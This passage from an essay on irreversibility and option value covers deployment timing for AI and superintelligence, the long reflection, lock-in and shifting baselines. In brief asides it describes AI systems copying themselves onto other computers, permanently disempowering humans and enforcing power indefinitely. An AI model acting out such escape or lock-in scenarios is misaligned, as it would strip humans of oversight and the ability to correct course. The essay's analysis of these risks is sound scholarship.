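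Lessons from small failures are most useful when large failures resemble them. A leaking valve at one chemical plant can teach engineers how to prevent a much bigger leak at another. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses accidents that begin with something nobody had thought of, or with a rare combination of events in a thoroughly tested and analysed system. It recommends repeating risk assessments more as practice in responding to surprises than for the numbers they produce. Such practice might help with a sudden AI failure like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It would be less useful against a gradual loss of human influence, which might happen without any sudden failure.

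The damage also has to stay local, so that someone is left to learn from it and put it right. If ten cities run their hospitals with different AI systems, a fault in one system leaves nine cities able to help and avoid the same mistake. If all ten use the same system, the first serious fault could affect every hospital at once. Wildavsky gave the same reason for wanting several sources of energy.

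People may not act on even a clear lesson if caution puts them at a disadvantage to rivals. A data centre that one town refuses may be built a few miles away, and an AI company that pauses after an accident may lose its customers to one that carries on. The differences Jedlička expects between countries could therefore help people discover which policies work, but also make the more cautious policies harder to keep.

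## How irreversibility changes a choice made under uncertainty

People who trust trial and error would use a new technology and correct it if it does harm, while people who fear permanent damage would wait until they know more. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s and can say fairly exactly when each approach is better, which depends largely on whether people would learn anything by waiting.

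### What a now-or-never calculation misses

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. It doesn't know how much people will value the wilderness in thirty years, and it can't restore the valley afterwards. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the dam's average benefits with its average costs and recommends building if the benefits are larger. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this method undervalues waiting if the government expects to learn more. Claude Henry published the same result that year. If the government waits, it can learn how much people value the valley and still build the dam if few people care, whereas building first removes the option of preserving the valley.

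The same reasoning applies to a technology. Suppose a society can deploy a new system and gain 1 immediately (the units could be billions of pounds). There is a 90% chance that the system is benign and later brings a further 10, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and later causes a loss of 100. If nobody can withdraw the system, deploying it is worth, on average,

**1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0**

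A planner who thought the choice was now or never would be indifferent between deploying the system and not deploying it. But if laboratory tests will soon reveal whether the system is harmful, a society can wait for the results and deploy it only if it is benign. Waiting loses the early gain of 1 and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The whole improvement comes from not deploying the system in the one case in ten where it would do harm, since waiting does not make the system itself any safer.

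This requires uncertainty and irreversibility. It also requires an opportunity to learn, as an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis points out. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only lose the 1.

### Option value and quasi-option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice available when people may learn more before they have to make it. Arrow and Fisher were interested in the part that comes specifically from learning, and called it quasi-option value. If B is the later benefit of deploying the system, which may be negative, and never deploying it is worth zero, then

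**quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)**

E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the first term, people learn B before choosing, so they get 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, which averages 9. In the second, they choose later without having learned anything. Deploying would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so they don't deploy and get 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9.

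Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that this figure can never be negative, because someone who learns the truth can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. The figure also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages.

Quasi-option value is only part of the reason to wait, and it is easy to misuse. Suppose the harmful outcome causes a loss of 40 instead of 100. Deploying irreversibly now is worth 1 + 9 − 4 = 6. Waiting and learning is still worth 9, and waiting without learning is worth 5, because the society would deploy later anyway. The quasi-option value is 9 − 5 = 4. A planner might mistakenly compare 6 with 4 and deploy immediately, when the correct comparison is with 9, the full value of waiting and learning.

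Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, identifies what this planner left out. Someone who waits also keeps the ability to deploy later, which is worth something even if she learns nothing. Traeger calls this the simple option value, and here it is 5. The two parts add up to the full option value:

**option value = quasi-option value + simple option value = 4 + 5 = 9**

Deploying now is right only if it is worth more than this total.

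Investors often use another measure, from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the value of being able to choose when to act, compared with having to decide now or never. With a loss of 40, this value is 9 − 6 = 3. Fisher argued that this measure and quasi-option value were equivalent, but Traeger shows that they generally differ. Both equal 9 in the original example, where the loss is 100.

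These results are well established for all-or-nothing choices, but economists have argued for decades about choices of degree, such as how much to emit or how large a factory to build. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review work suggesting that the prospect of learning often fails to make people more cautious here. For example, a firm that will learn the price of its product before hiring workers might build a larger factory than it otherwise would. Narain and colleagues argue that earlier writers defined flexibility too narrowly and that the real exceptions are rare. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a related paper, finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another.

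### When people can withdraw the technology

If people can withdraw the system when it proves harmful, limiting the total loss to 5 instead of 100, deployment is worth 1 + 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, slightly more than waiting. If the total loss were 10, deploying and waiting would both be worth 9. In this example, deploying first is therefore better only if people can limit the loss to less than a tenth of the full amount. This gives a threshold for Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct with little loss.

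The calculation assumes that people always notice the harm in time. Let q be the probability that they do, and suppose they suffer the full loss of 100 when they miss it. Deployment is then worth

**10 − 0.1 × [5q + 100(1 − q)] = 9.5q**

If the chance of noticing, q, is 50%, deployment is worth 4.75, about half as much as waiting. Deployment beats waiting only if q is above about 95%. People might notice that reliably when a system fails in an obvious way. They would be much less likely to do so with the losses described by Bostrom and by Kulveit and colleagues, where incomes rise while something else disappears.

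The 95% threshold also assumes that waiting reveals the truth perfectly, which real tests rarely do. But a fairly poor test can be enough. With an even chance of noticing harm in use, each harmful system that society deploys costs 52.5 on average. A test that caught one harmful system in five would save 0.1 × 0.2 × 52.5 = 1.05, just more than the early gain that society loses by waiting for it. (This assumes that the systems the test catches are no easier to spot in use than the others.)

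If people were certain to notice the harm once the technology was in use, even a perfect test would save only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so it wouldn't be worth waiting for. Testing beforehand is most valuable for technologies whose harm people would struggle to notice or undo later.

### Gradual adoption when evidence comes with time

So far the choice has been to deploy everywhere or nowhere. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology like AI. In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back. In one of the paper's examples, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that these harmed learning.

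A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

**μ × λ × η × the long-run loss from being stuck**

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind (μ) is 20%, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is (λ) is 5%, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η) is 50%. A sector that adopts the technology at the start therefore has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in the first year. The new technology is no better than the old one at that point, so adopting it brings no immediate benefit to offset the risk.

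Each year without a disaster is evidence that there may never be one. With these numbers, μ falls to about 8% after twenty years and about 3% after forty. The new technology also becomes more productive, so adoption starts slowly in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and then accelerates. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60.

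Society should sometimes adopt a better technology more slowly, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. And when output is going to grow very quickly, a few years' delay sacrifices little compared with what a disaster could destroy. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. The same happens in the worked example, where a company that would suffer less than 10 of the loss of 100 would deploy the irreversible system immediately, even if tests were about to show whether it was harmful. A government could correct this by taxing each sector by the expected damage that companies ignore. If it cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors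 until the risk has fallen far enough.

The forecast of 40 to 60 years is illustrative, and the two economists stress how uncertain its inputs are. They set μ at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The disaster they model is milder than an existential catastrophe, because the economy survives and about half the sectors return to the old technology.

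### When only use teaches

The most questionable assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Arrow and Fisher had assumed the same about land, and Hanemann calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). Acemoglu and Lensman think the assumption is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use.

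In the worked example, society should hold the system back if tests are coming, but deploy it at once if only use can reveal the harm. In the second case, society learns nothing by waiting. If it deploys later, it takes the same gamble without the early gain of 1, and if it never deploys, it gets 0. Deploying now is worth 9.5q, so it beats both alternatives if there is any chance of noticing the harm in time. With an even chance, it is worth 4.75, compared with 3.75 for deploying later.

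Some things that people cannot test are still not worth trying. If the full loss were 200 instead of 100, deployment would be worth 19.5q − 10, so never deploying would be better unless q, the chance that people notice the harm, were at least 51%.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies to Acemoglu and Lensman with a model centred on learning by use, in which the probability of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If people can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is always a reason to adopt faster. It can justify adopting a technology that looks slightly harmful on average, because people will stop using it if it proves harmful and keep the benefits if it doesn't.

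When people cannot reverse adoption, the chance to learn affects their choice differently depending on what they would have done without it. Optimists, who would have adopted AI everywhere, should delay adoption in some sectors in case bad news arrives. Pessimists, who would not have adopted it at all, may now have a reason to start. Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that optimists should delay irreversible adoption if the learning can take place in laboratories.

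His rule can be combined with the worked example. Suppose a share x of the economy adopts the system irreversibly, and harm shows itself with probability x. If it does, nobody else adopts, but the early adopters are stuck. If it doesn't, everyone adopts. The value is

**x + 9 − 0.1 × [100x² + 100(1 − x)] = 11x − 10x² − 1**

The value of adoption is highest, at about 2, when 55% of the economy adopts. Adopting everywhere or nowhere is worth 0. A trial in less than a tenth of the economy would achieve nothing, because it would be so unlikely to reveal harm that finding none wouldn't justify wider adoption.

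A small trial is much more attractive if people can learn more from it than its size suggests. If a trial in a tenth of the economy were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worth 0.1 + 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.1, even if the early adopters were stuck with the technology. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments of this kind instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to adopt AI. The company can learn how to use the technology from a pilot without paying for full deployment, whereas it would learn nothing about its own needs by waiting.

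The same paper cites a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every step-by-step decision preserves a real option. The possible loss has to be bounded, which might not be true of a trial of an AI system that could copy itself onto other computers. There also has to be a genuine choice later about whether to continue, and a trial that created thousands of jobs and a powerful lobby might remove it.

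Which model fits better depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but may miss effects that depend on how millions of people respond. A test might show that AI makes school assessments harder without showing whether students will eventually learn more or less. Gradual disempowerment is also a social effect, and no laboratory could fully reproduce it. That seems to favour learning by use, but in Gans's model complete adoption reveals any harm by the next period. If the harm took thirty years to appear, people would spend those years entrenching the technology, and might no longer be able to act on what they learned. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are likely to appear sooner.

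He also suggests that governments could fund AI designs that the market neglects, so that there is an alternative if people learn late that the leading design is harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early military choices fixed the type of reactor and left safer or more efficient designs undeveloped.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Delay and precautions can both be irreversible, although the case for waiting assumes that delay is not. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examines this problem for pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases. A country that wants to keep its options open until it knows more has a reason to emit less, because it cannot quickly take the gas back out of the air. It also has a reason to adopt the opposite policy and build fewer expensive pollution-control plants, because it cannot recover the money if the damage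 turns out to be mild.

Alistair and David Ulph went further in their 1994 paper *Global Warming: Why Irreversibility May Not Require Lower Current Emissions of Greenhouse Gases*. In models of this kind, emissions are irreversible in the sense that they cannot fall below zero. That limit matters only if people might later want to go below it. If even the worst news would make them want to cut emissions by only 80%, they could still do so, and the prospect of learning more would give them no extra reason to cut now. Economists disagree about whether the irreversibility of emissions or of investment matters more.

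Waiting may also lose some benefits permanently. Aird points out that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes misses a window of opportunity. Suppose that in the worked example, waiting for the test results permanently cuts the later benefit from 10 to 5. Waiting is then worth 4.5, slightly less than deploying a system whose harm people have an even chance of noticing. Waiting is still much better than deploying a system that nobody can withdraw, which is worth 0.

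Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* turns option value into a legal principle. When regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should give up something now to keep the option of preventing it later. But Sunstein adds that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides. Regulators therefore have to compare how large and how likely the permanent losses are on each side, and how much they would learn before each loss became unavoidable.

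### How long to delay superintelligence

Both launching and delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most diseases. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

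In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if a launch succeeds. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone is above about 97%. But this again treats the choice as now or never. If safety research is reducing the risk, people may do better to wait, and Bostrom derives the best delay:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

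Here p is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the logarithm is negative, people should launch immediately. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk is still about 19%. If it starts at 5%, the best delay is zero. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

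Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. This plan is a compromise between waiting for laboratory results and learning by use, and it relies on developers being able to contain and study the system safely before they release it.

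Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. People then do better with a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing than with a fixed launch date. The benefit of this policy is a form of quasi-option value. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

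A pause might itself be hard to reverse. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. Work might move to less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors would feel the same. He regards a pause by a single leading developer as less risky in this respect, since it ends when competitors catch up.

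In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. When Bostrom introduced the paper on an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall.

The most important of these is probably the future generations who would never exist if a launch went wrong. Suppose a launch now has a 95% chance of success. In Bostrom's basic model, another year of research is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than about 2.3 percentage points, because about one person in forty dies while waiting. If the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival, those deaths don't count, and the drawback of waiting is the risk that something else destroys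 humanity first. If that risk is 0.1% a year, another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by 0.1 points. A model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, gives the same kind of rule, that waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than the background danger accumulates.

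## Option value as a reason to prevent existential catastrophe

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence assumes that people know what they want from it, which is longer and healthier lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he considered the possibility that people are mistaken about what makes a future good, and may not yet be able to imagine the best ones. If so, he argued, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability, so people have a reason to prevent one even if they have no settled idea of what a good future would be.

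Bostrom thought humanity should try to reach a position where people have far more knowledge, sounder judgement, far better ways of solving global coordination problems, and far more technology and resources than they have now. They would also need to get there without corrupting their values. Coordination, technology and resources widen the range of things people can do. Knowledge and judgement help them see what each choice would lead to, and uncorrupted values make them want to choose well.

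A civilisation that acquired very powerful technology before it had the judgement and coordination to handle it might destroy itself, so developing technology as fast as possible could be a mistake.

Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in flight. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for a long time, and it can coast once it reaches space, but in between it has to burn fuel to stay up. If the crew throttled back until the rocket hovered, the fuel would last longer, but the rocket would eventually fall. They would do better to burn the fuel faster and reach space. Bostrom concluded that people should look for a sustainable trajectory, which may pass through conditions that nobody could sustain.

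If he is right, neither growing danger nor stable conditions prove whether humanity is on a harmful trajectory. Danger may also grow during a successful ascent, and a hovering rocket is stable only until its fuel runs out.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed what humanity should do once it is safe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then spend a long time working out what it really wants before doing anything that could permanently settle large parts of its future, such as genetically redesigning human beings. Ord calls this period the Long Reflection.

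MacAskill gave his reasons in two interviews excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. He imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years before they settle other stars. For a civilisation that might last billions of years, he says, this is like a person spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. He calls it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. AI could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgements to people, at least to begin with.

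Hanson (2021) objects in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that irreversible change is quite common. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous effort. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Ord hopes that a minimal set of binding international rules would be enough for existential security, but Hanson thinks the long reflection would need an actual world government.

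Hanson also fears that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to move on, and the reflection would become the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critique that Hanson quotes, doubts that people could even reach the reflection without making momentous and irreversible political decisions.

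In a forum discussion of Hanson's post, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible in principle and allowing those that are just very hard to reverse. Another answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and coordination a reversal would take, and that if any amount of effort is allowed, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. That is a problem for a general rule, but people could instead list the specific choices they want to postpone. A ban on sending self-copying probes to other stars would be much less intrusive than a ban on lasting social change, but it would also do less, because people's values could still drift while they waited.

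### Who would hold the option

Bostrom's argument requires later generations to use their freedom well, though it doesn't require anyone to wait 10,000 years. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if people continue to exist, they can always let themselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce their numbers. On this view, even someone who fears that the future will contain more suffering than happiness has a reason to prevent extinction now, because people can still make that choice later if the fear proves justified.

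Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, replies that later generations would need both the ability and the motivation to change course. A society with both would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, and would seldom be heading for a terrible future. The essay *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same point about dystopias, whose inhabitants are very unlikely to be able to reflect carefully and then agree to stop.

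Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider what later generations would need to reject space settlement on moral grounds. Those generations would need good values, a good understanding of what settlement would lead to, and enough unselfishness to resist strong economic incentives. They would also have to coordinate, since a single group could settle space even if everyone else refrained. Small improvements in each respect might achieve nothing, because a society that fell short in any of them would still settle space.

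Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers. They suppose an even chance that careful reflection would lead people to care mainly about preventing suffering, and an even chance that it would lead them to value creating good lives as well. Separately, there is an even chance that the future is well governed, by people with the values that reflection would support, and an even chance that it is badly governed, by people or machines indifferent to those values. Settling space is then worth:

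| What reflection would support | Badly governed future | Well-governed future |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good lives as well | −5 | 100 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the average is −3.75. If a well-governed society found that it should mainly prevent suffering, it would call off the settlement and turn −10 into 0. That raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If badly governed societies also stopped when they should, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. More than nine-tenths of the potential harm is in the badly governed futures, where nobody would use the option.

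The result is less stark in a larger model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. In that model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option is worth 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, people who could stop every bad future would gain about 0.22, so 0.07 is roughly a third of the possible benefit. They call the option value "fairly moderate". The option is worth more to someone who trusts future people but is unsure which moral view is right, since those people may find out. It doesn't help someone whose main worry is that future decision-makers won't care about morality.

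An option can even do harm when someone else gets to exercise it. Fisher's result that quasi-option value is never negative assumes that the same person learns and chooses, with the same aims throughout. One commenter on the essay about dystopias would trust their own later judgement much more than humanity's, because a human-run future might endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous suffering for larger benefits.

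### What better government would add

Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that extinction rules out any later correction, whereas a badly governed society might still reform. If one in five badly governed societies in the invented example reforms before it settles space, well-governed futures make up 60% of the total instead of 50%. The average then rises from −1.25 to 9, which makes survival worthwhile.

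Work today to improve future decision-making would have the same effect if it raised the share of well-governed futures by ten percentage points. Bostrom's argument already includes such work, since he wanted people to improve their ability to steer the future as well as preserve it.

Most of this gain comes from well-governed societies doing more good. Hardly any comes from the option to stop, whose value rises only from 2.5 to 3. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "option value" only for the choice not to settle space, and count the other benefits of wiser descendants separately. Bostrom was concerned with every kind of steering, so they disagree partly about what the term covers. On either usage, option value still depends on how likely future people are to govern well.

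The reply is most convincing for ordinary human misrule, because dictators die and their successors may be better. It is much weaker if, as the researcher Lukas Gloor expects, the worst futures come about because events become irreversible before compassionate people can control them. Anthony DiGiovanni, another researcher quoted in the essay on dystopias, gives two ways this could happen. AI could permanently disempower humans, or people could settle distant stars before they had reflected enough and then be too far apart to coordinate.

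Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. Later generations will know more about the world, and some of what they learn could change which dangers seem worst. Even after a long reflection, they may still have suffering to prevent.

None of these critics concludes that people should welcome extinction. The essay on dystopias recommends devoting some effort to making the future better if humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing extinction is probably good on most of the moral views they consider, mainly for reasons other than option value. They expect future people to hold the values we would hold on reflection much more often than the opposite values, and they note that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and coordination too.

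The criticism is also weaker against other ways of keeping options open. A commenter pointed out that someone who expects the future to be bad has reason to regret humanity's survival, but still has reason to prevent an undesirable lock-in. The essay's author largely agreed, but added that a bad lock-in could occasionally be worth having if it prevented a worse one.

### Lock-in short of catastrophe

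Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this is too narrow, because some smaller losses could last just as long. For example, a society can survive and remain tolerable but permanently lose some of its better options.

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its overall effect is

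**(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)**

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, which Maxipok leaves out, is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In Forethought's example, terrorists could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons, and a strong world government would cut that risk from 1% to zero. But the government would lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a good future is worth 100, the government's effect is 0.01 × 100 − 1 × 5 = −4, yet under Maxipok, creating it would still be the right choice.

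The answer could change if people had a chance of dissolving the government once the danger had passed. Ignoring the harm it did in the meantime, they would lose nothing if they succeeded and 5 if they failed. Creating the government would be worthwhile if they had more than an 80% chance of success, because the expected loss would then be less than 1. They would probably find it easier to estimate the risk from the weapons than the long-run value of the diversity they were giving up.

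Maxipok would do little harm if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the ideal, although he acknowledged that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied continuously in value. Forethought doubts that good civilisations would converge. A dictator might know what was good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Different groups might also divide up space, and if some used their share well while others wasted it, the value of the future could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal.

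The 5% loss also has to last. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's trajectory as a curve of value over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If humanity survives for millions of years, lowering the curve by 5% for a century removes almost none of that value, but lowering it by 5% permanently removes 5% of it.

Forethought describes two ways a loss could become permanent. AI systems as capable as people could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because unlike human officials they could keep exact copies of themselves and check that their goals had not changed. And if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them permanently. Less dramatic events could lead to either outcome. For example, a dictator who was secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and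 by then have AI that could keep him in power indefinitely.

Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. This judgement concerns unprecedented mechanisms, and no known institution has lasted nearly as long as lock-in would require. But the argument holds even if lock-in is uncertain. In the world government example, a one-in-four chance that the damage would be permanent is enough to outweigh the 1% reduction in extinction risk.

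People could respond by delaying lock-in or improving what becomes locked in. To delay it, Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. Such expiry clauses make rules easier to reverse, because opponents don't need a majority to repeal them. They work only if governments remain free to let the treaty lapse, which they might not be if AI systems were enforcing it. To improve what becomes locked in, Forethought recommends more moral debate beforehand, and sharing power over advanced AI among several countries and companies.

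### Why the danger has to fall

Keeping options open is worth little if people are unlikely to survive long enough to use them. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, explores this with a simple model that he attributes to Ord. Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

**v × (1 − r) / r**

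At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people halve the risk this century but can't affect later ones. If the risk was 20%, their chance of survival rises by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries on average, counting this one. If the risk was 2%, their chance rises by one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries. Either way, they gain half a century's worth of value. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent, but if the same danger returns every century, it also shortens the future that survivors can expect.

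If each century is worth more than the one before, preventing catastrophe is less valuable when the risk is high. When value grows by the same amount each century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as this century itself if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and fifty times as much if it is 0.2%.

Thorstad concludes that people who think the current risk is very high can best defend the enormous value of prevention by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries. That value falls to less than half a century if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and to 1.6 centuries if the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%.

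He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does this weekend, so she might as well enjoy the time she has left.

Bostrom's rocket analogy assumes that humanity can reach a safer condition, while Thorstad asks why anyone should expect it to. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united, but Thorstad doubts that this would reduce the risk enough. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting them with everyone else would give their governments less than seven times as many people to protect. He thinks the risk would have to fall much further than this increase could explain. Safety technology can also create dangers. For example, a system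 for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim them at the Earth.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agency able to manage existential risks. His argument therefore leaves open whether the risk will stay high, but it shows how much the case for prevention depends on people being able to lower the risk and keep it low.

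The long reflection depends on this even more. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years of debate. At 20%, the chance would be about one in five billion, which is why Ord and MacAskill put existential security first. But a permanent dictatorship might also reduce the risk of extinction to 0.1% per century, and people could then survive the full 10,000 years without ever being free to act on what they learned.

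## Whether people notice slow change, and whether their standards change with it

Keeping options open helps only if later generations notice a harmful change and still consider it harmful. Ecologists and psychologists have tested how well people notice slow change. Whether people would still consider a change harmful is a harder question, because a technology may change the values they use to judge it.

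### Each generation's idea of normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it knew at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts from the depleted stocks, so nobody adds up the whole decline. Pauly's evidence was anecdotal. For example, a colleague's grandfather had been annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna that tangled themselves in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

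Later researchers found the pattern in surveys. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in one Brazilian community, 73% of the older beach fishermen regarded a certain shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 such studies from 30 countries. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%), older people remembered a better environment or perceived more decline than younger people did. The pattern was most consistent for depleted resources such as fish (22 of 23 measures) and less so for climate (24 of 31). Some differences were large. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest.

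The review counted only the direction of each result, ignoring its size and statistical significance. The studies averaged only 2 out of 5 for quality, and about half did not control for any other difference between younger and older people, such as sex. About four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who work directly with nature. Surveys alone also cannot show whether younger or older people are right, since older people may remember the past as better than it was.

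A shifting baseline is a gap in knowledge. The young Brazilian fishermen would presumably have liked more sharks, and old catch records could correct their mistake about how many there used to be. But written records can have the same bias. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares natural traces of extreme weather over several centuries with what people wrote about it. The people who kept these records seem to have overstated or understated an event's severity depending on similar events before it. Measurements are less prone to this bias, but someone has to start taking them before the decline. To detect a slow loss of human influence, a civilisation would have to measure that influence while people still had it.

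### How quickly unusual conditions become ordinary

People can also lose track of a change within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They examined how often people in each county posted about the weather, and how far each week's temperature was from the local 1981–1990 average for that week.

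In cold weeks, people posted more about the weather when it was 3°C colder than average. But in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about it. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judged the weather mainly against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. The weather still affected their mood, though. Even after five to ten years of unusual temperatures, their posts on other subjects were more negative than normal.

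A simple model shows why this matters for slow harms. If conditions change at a steady rate and people compare the present with conditions a few years ago, then

**perceived change = change per year × age of the baseline in years**

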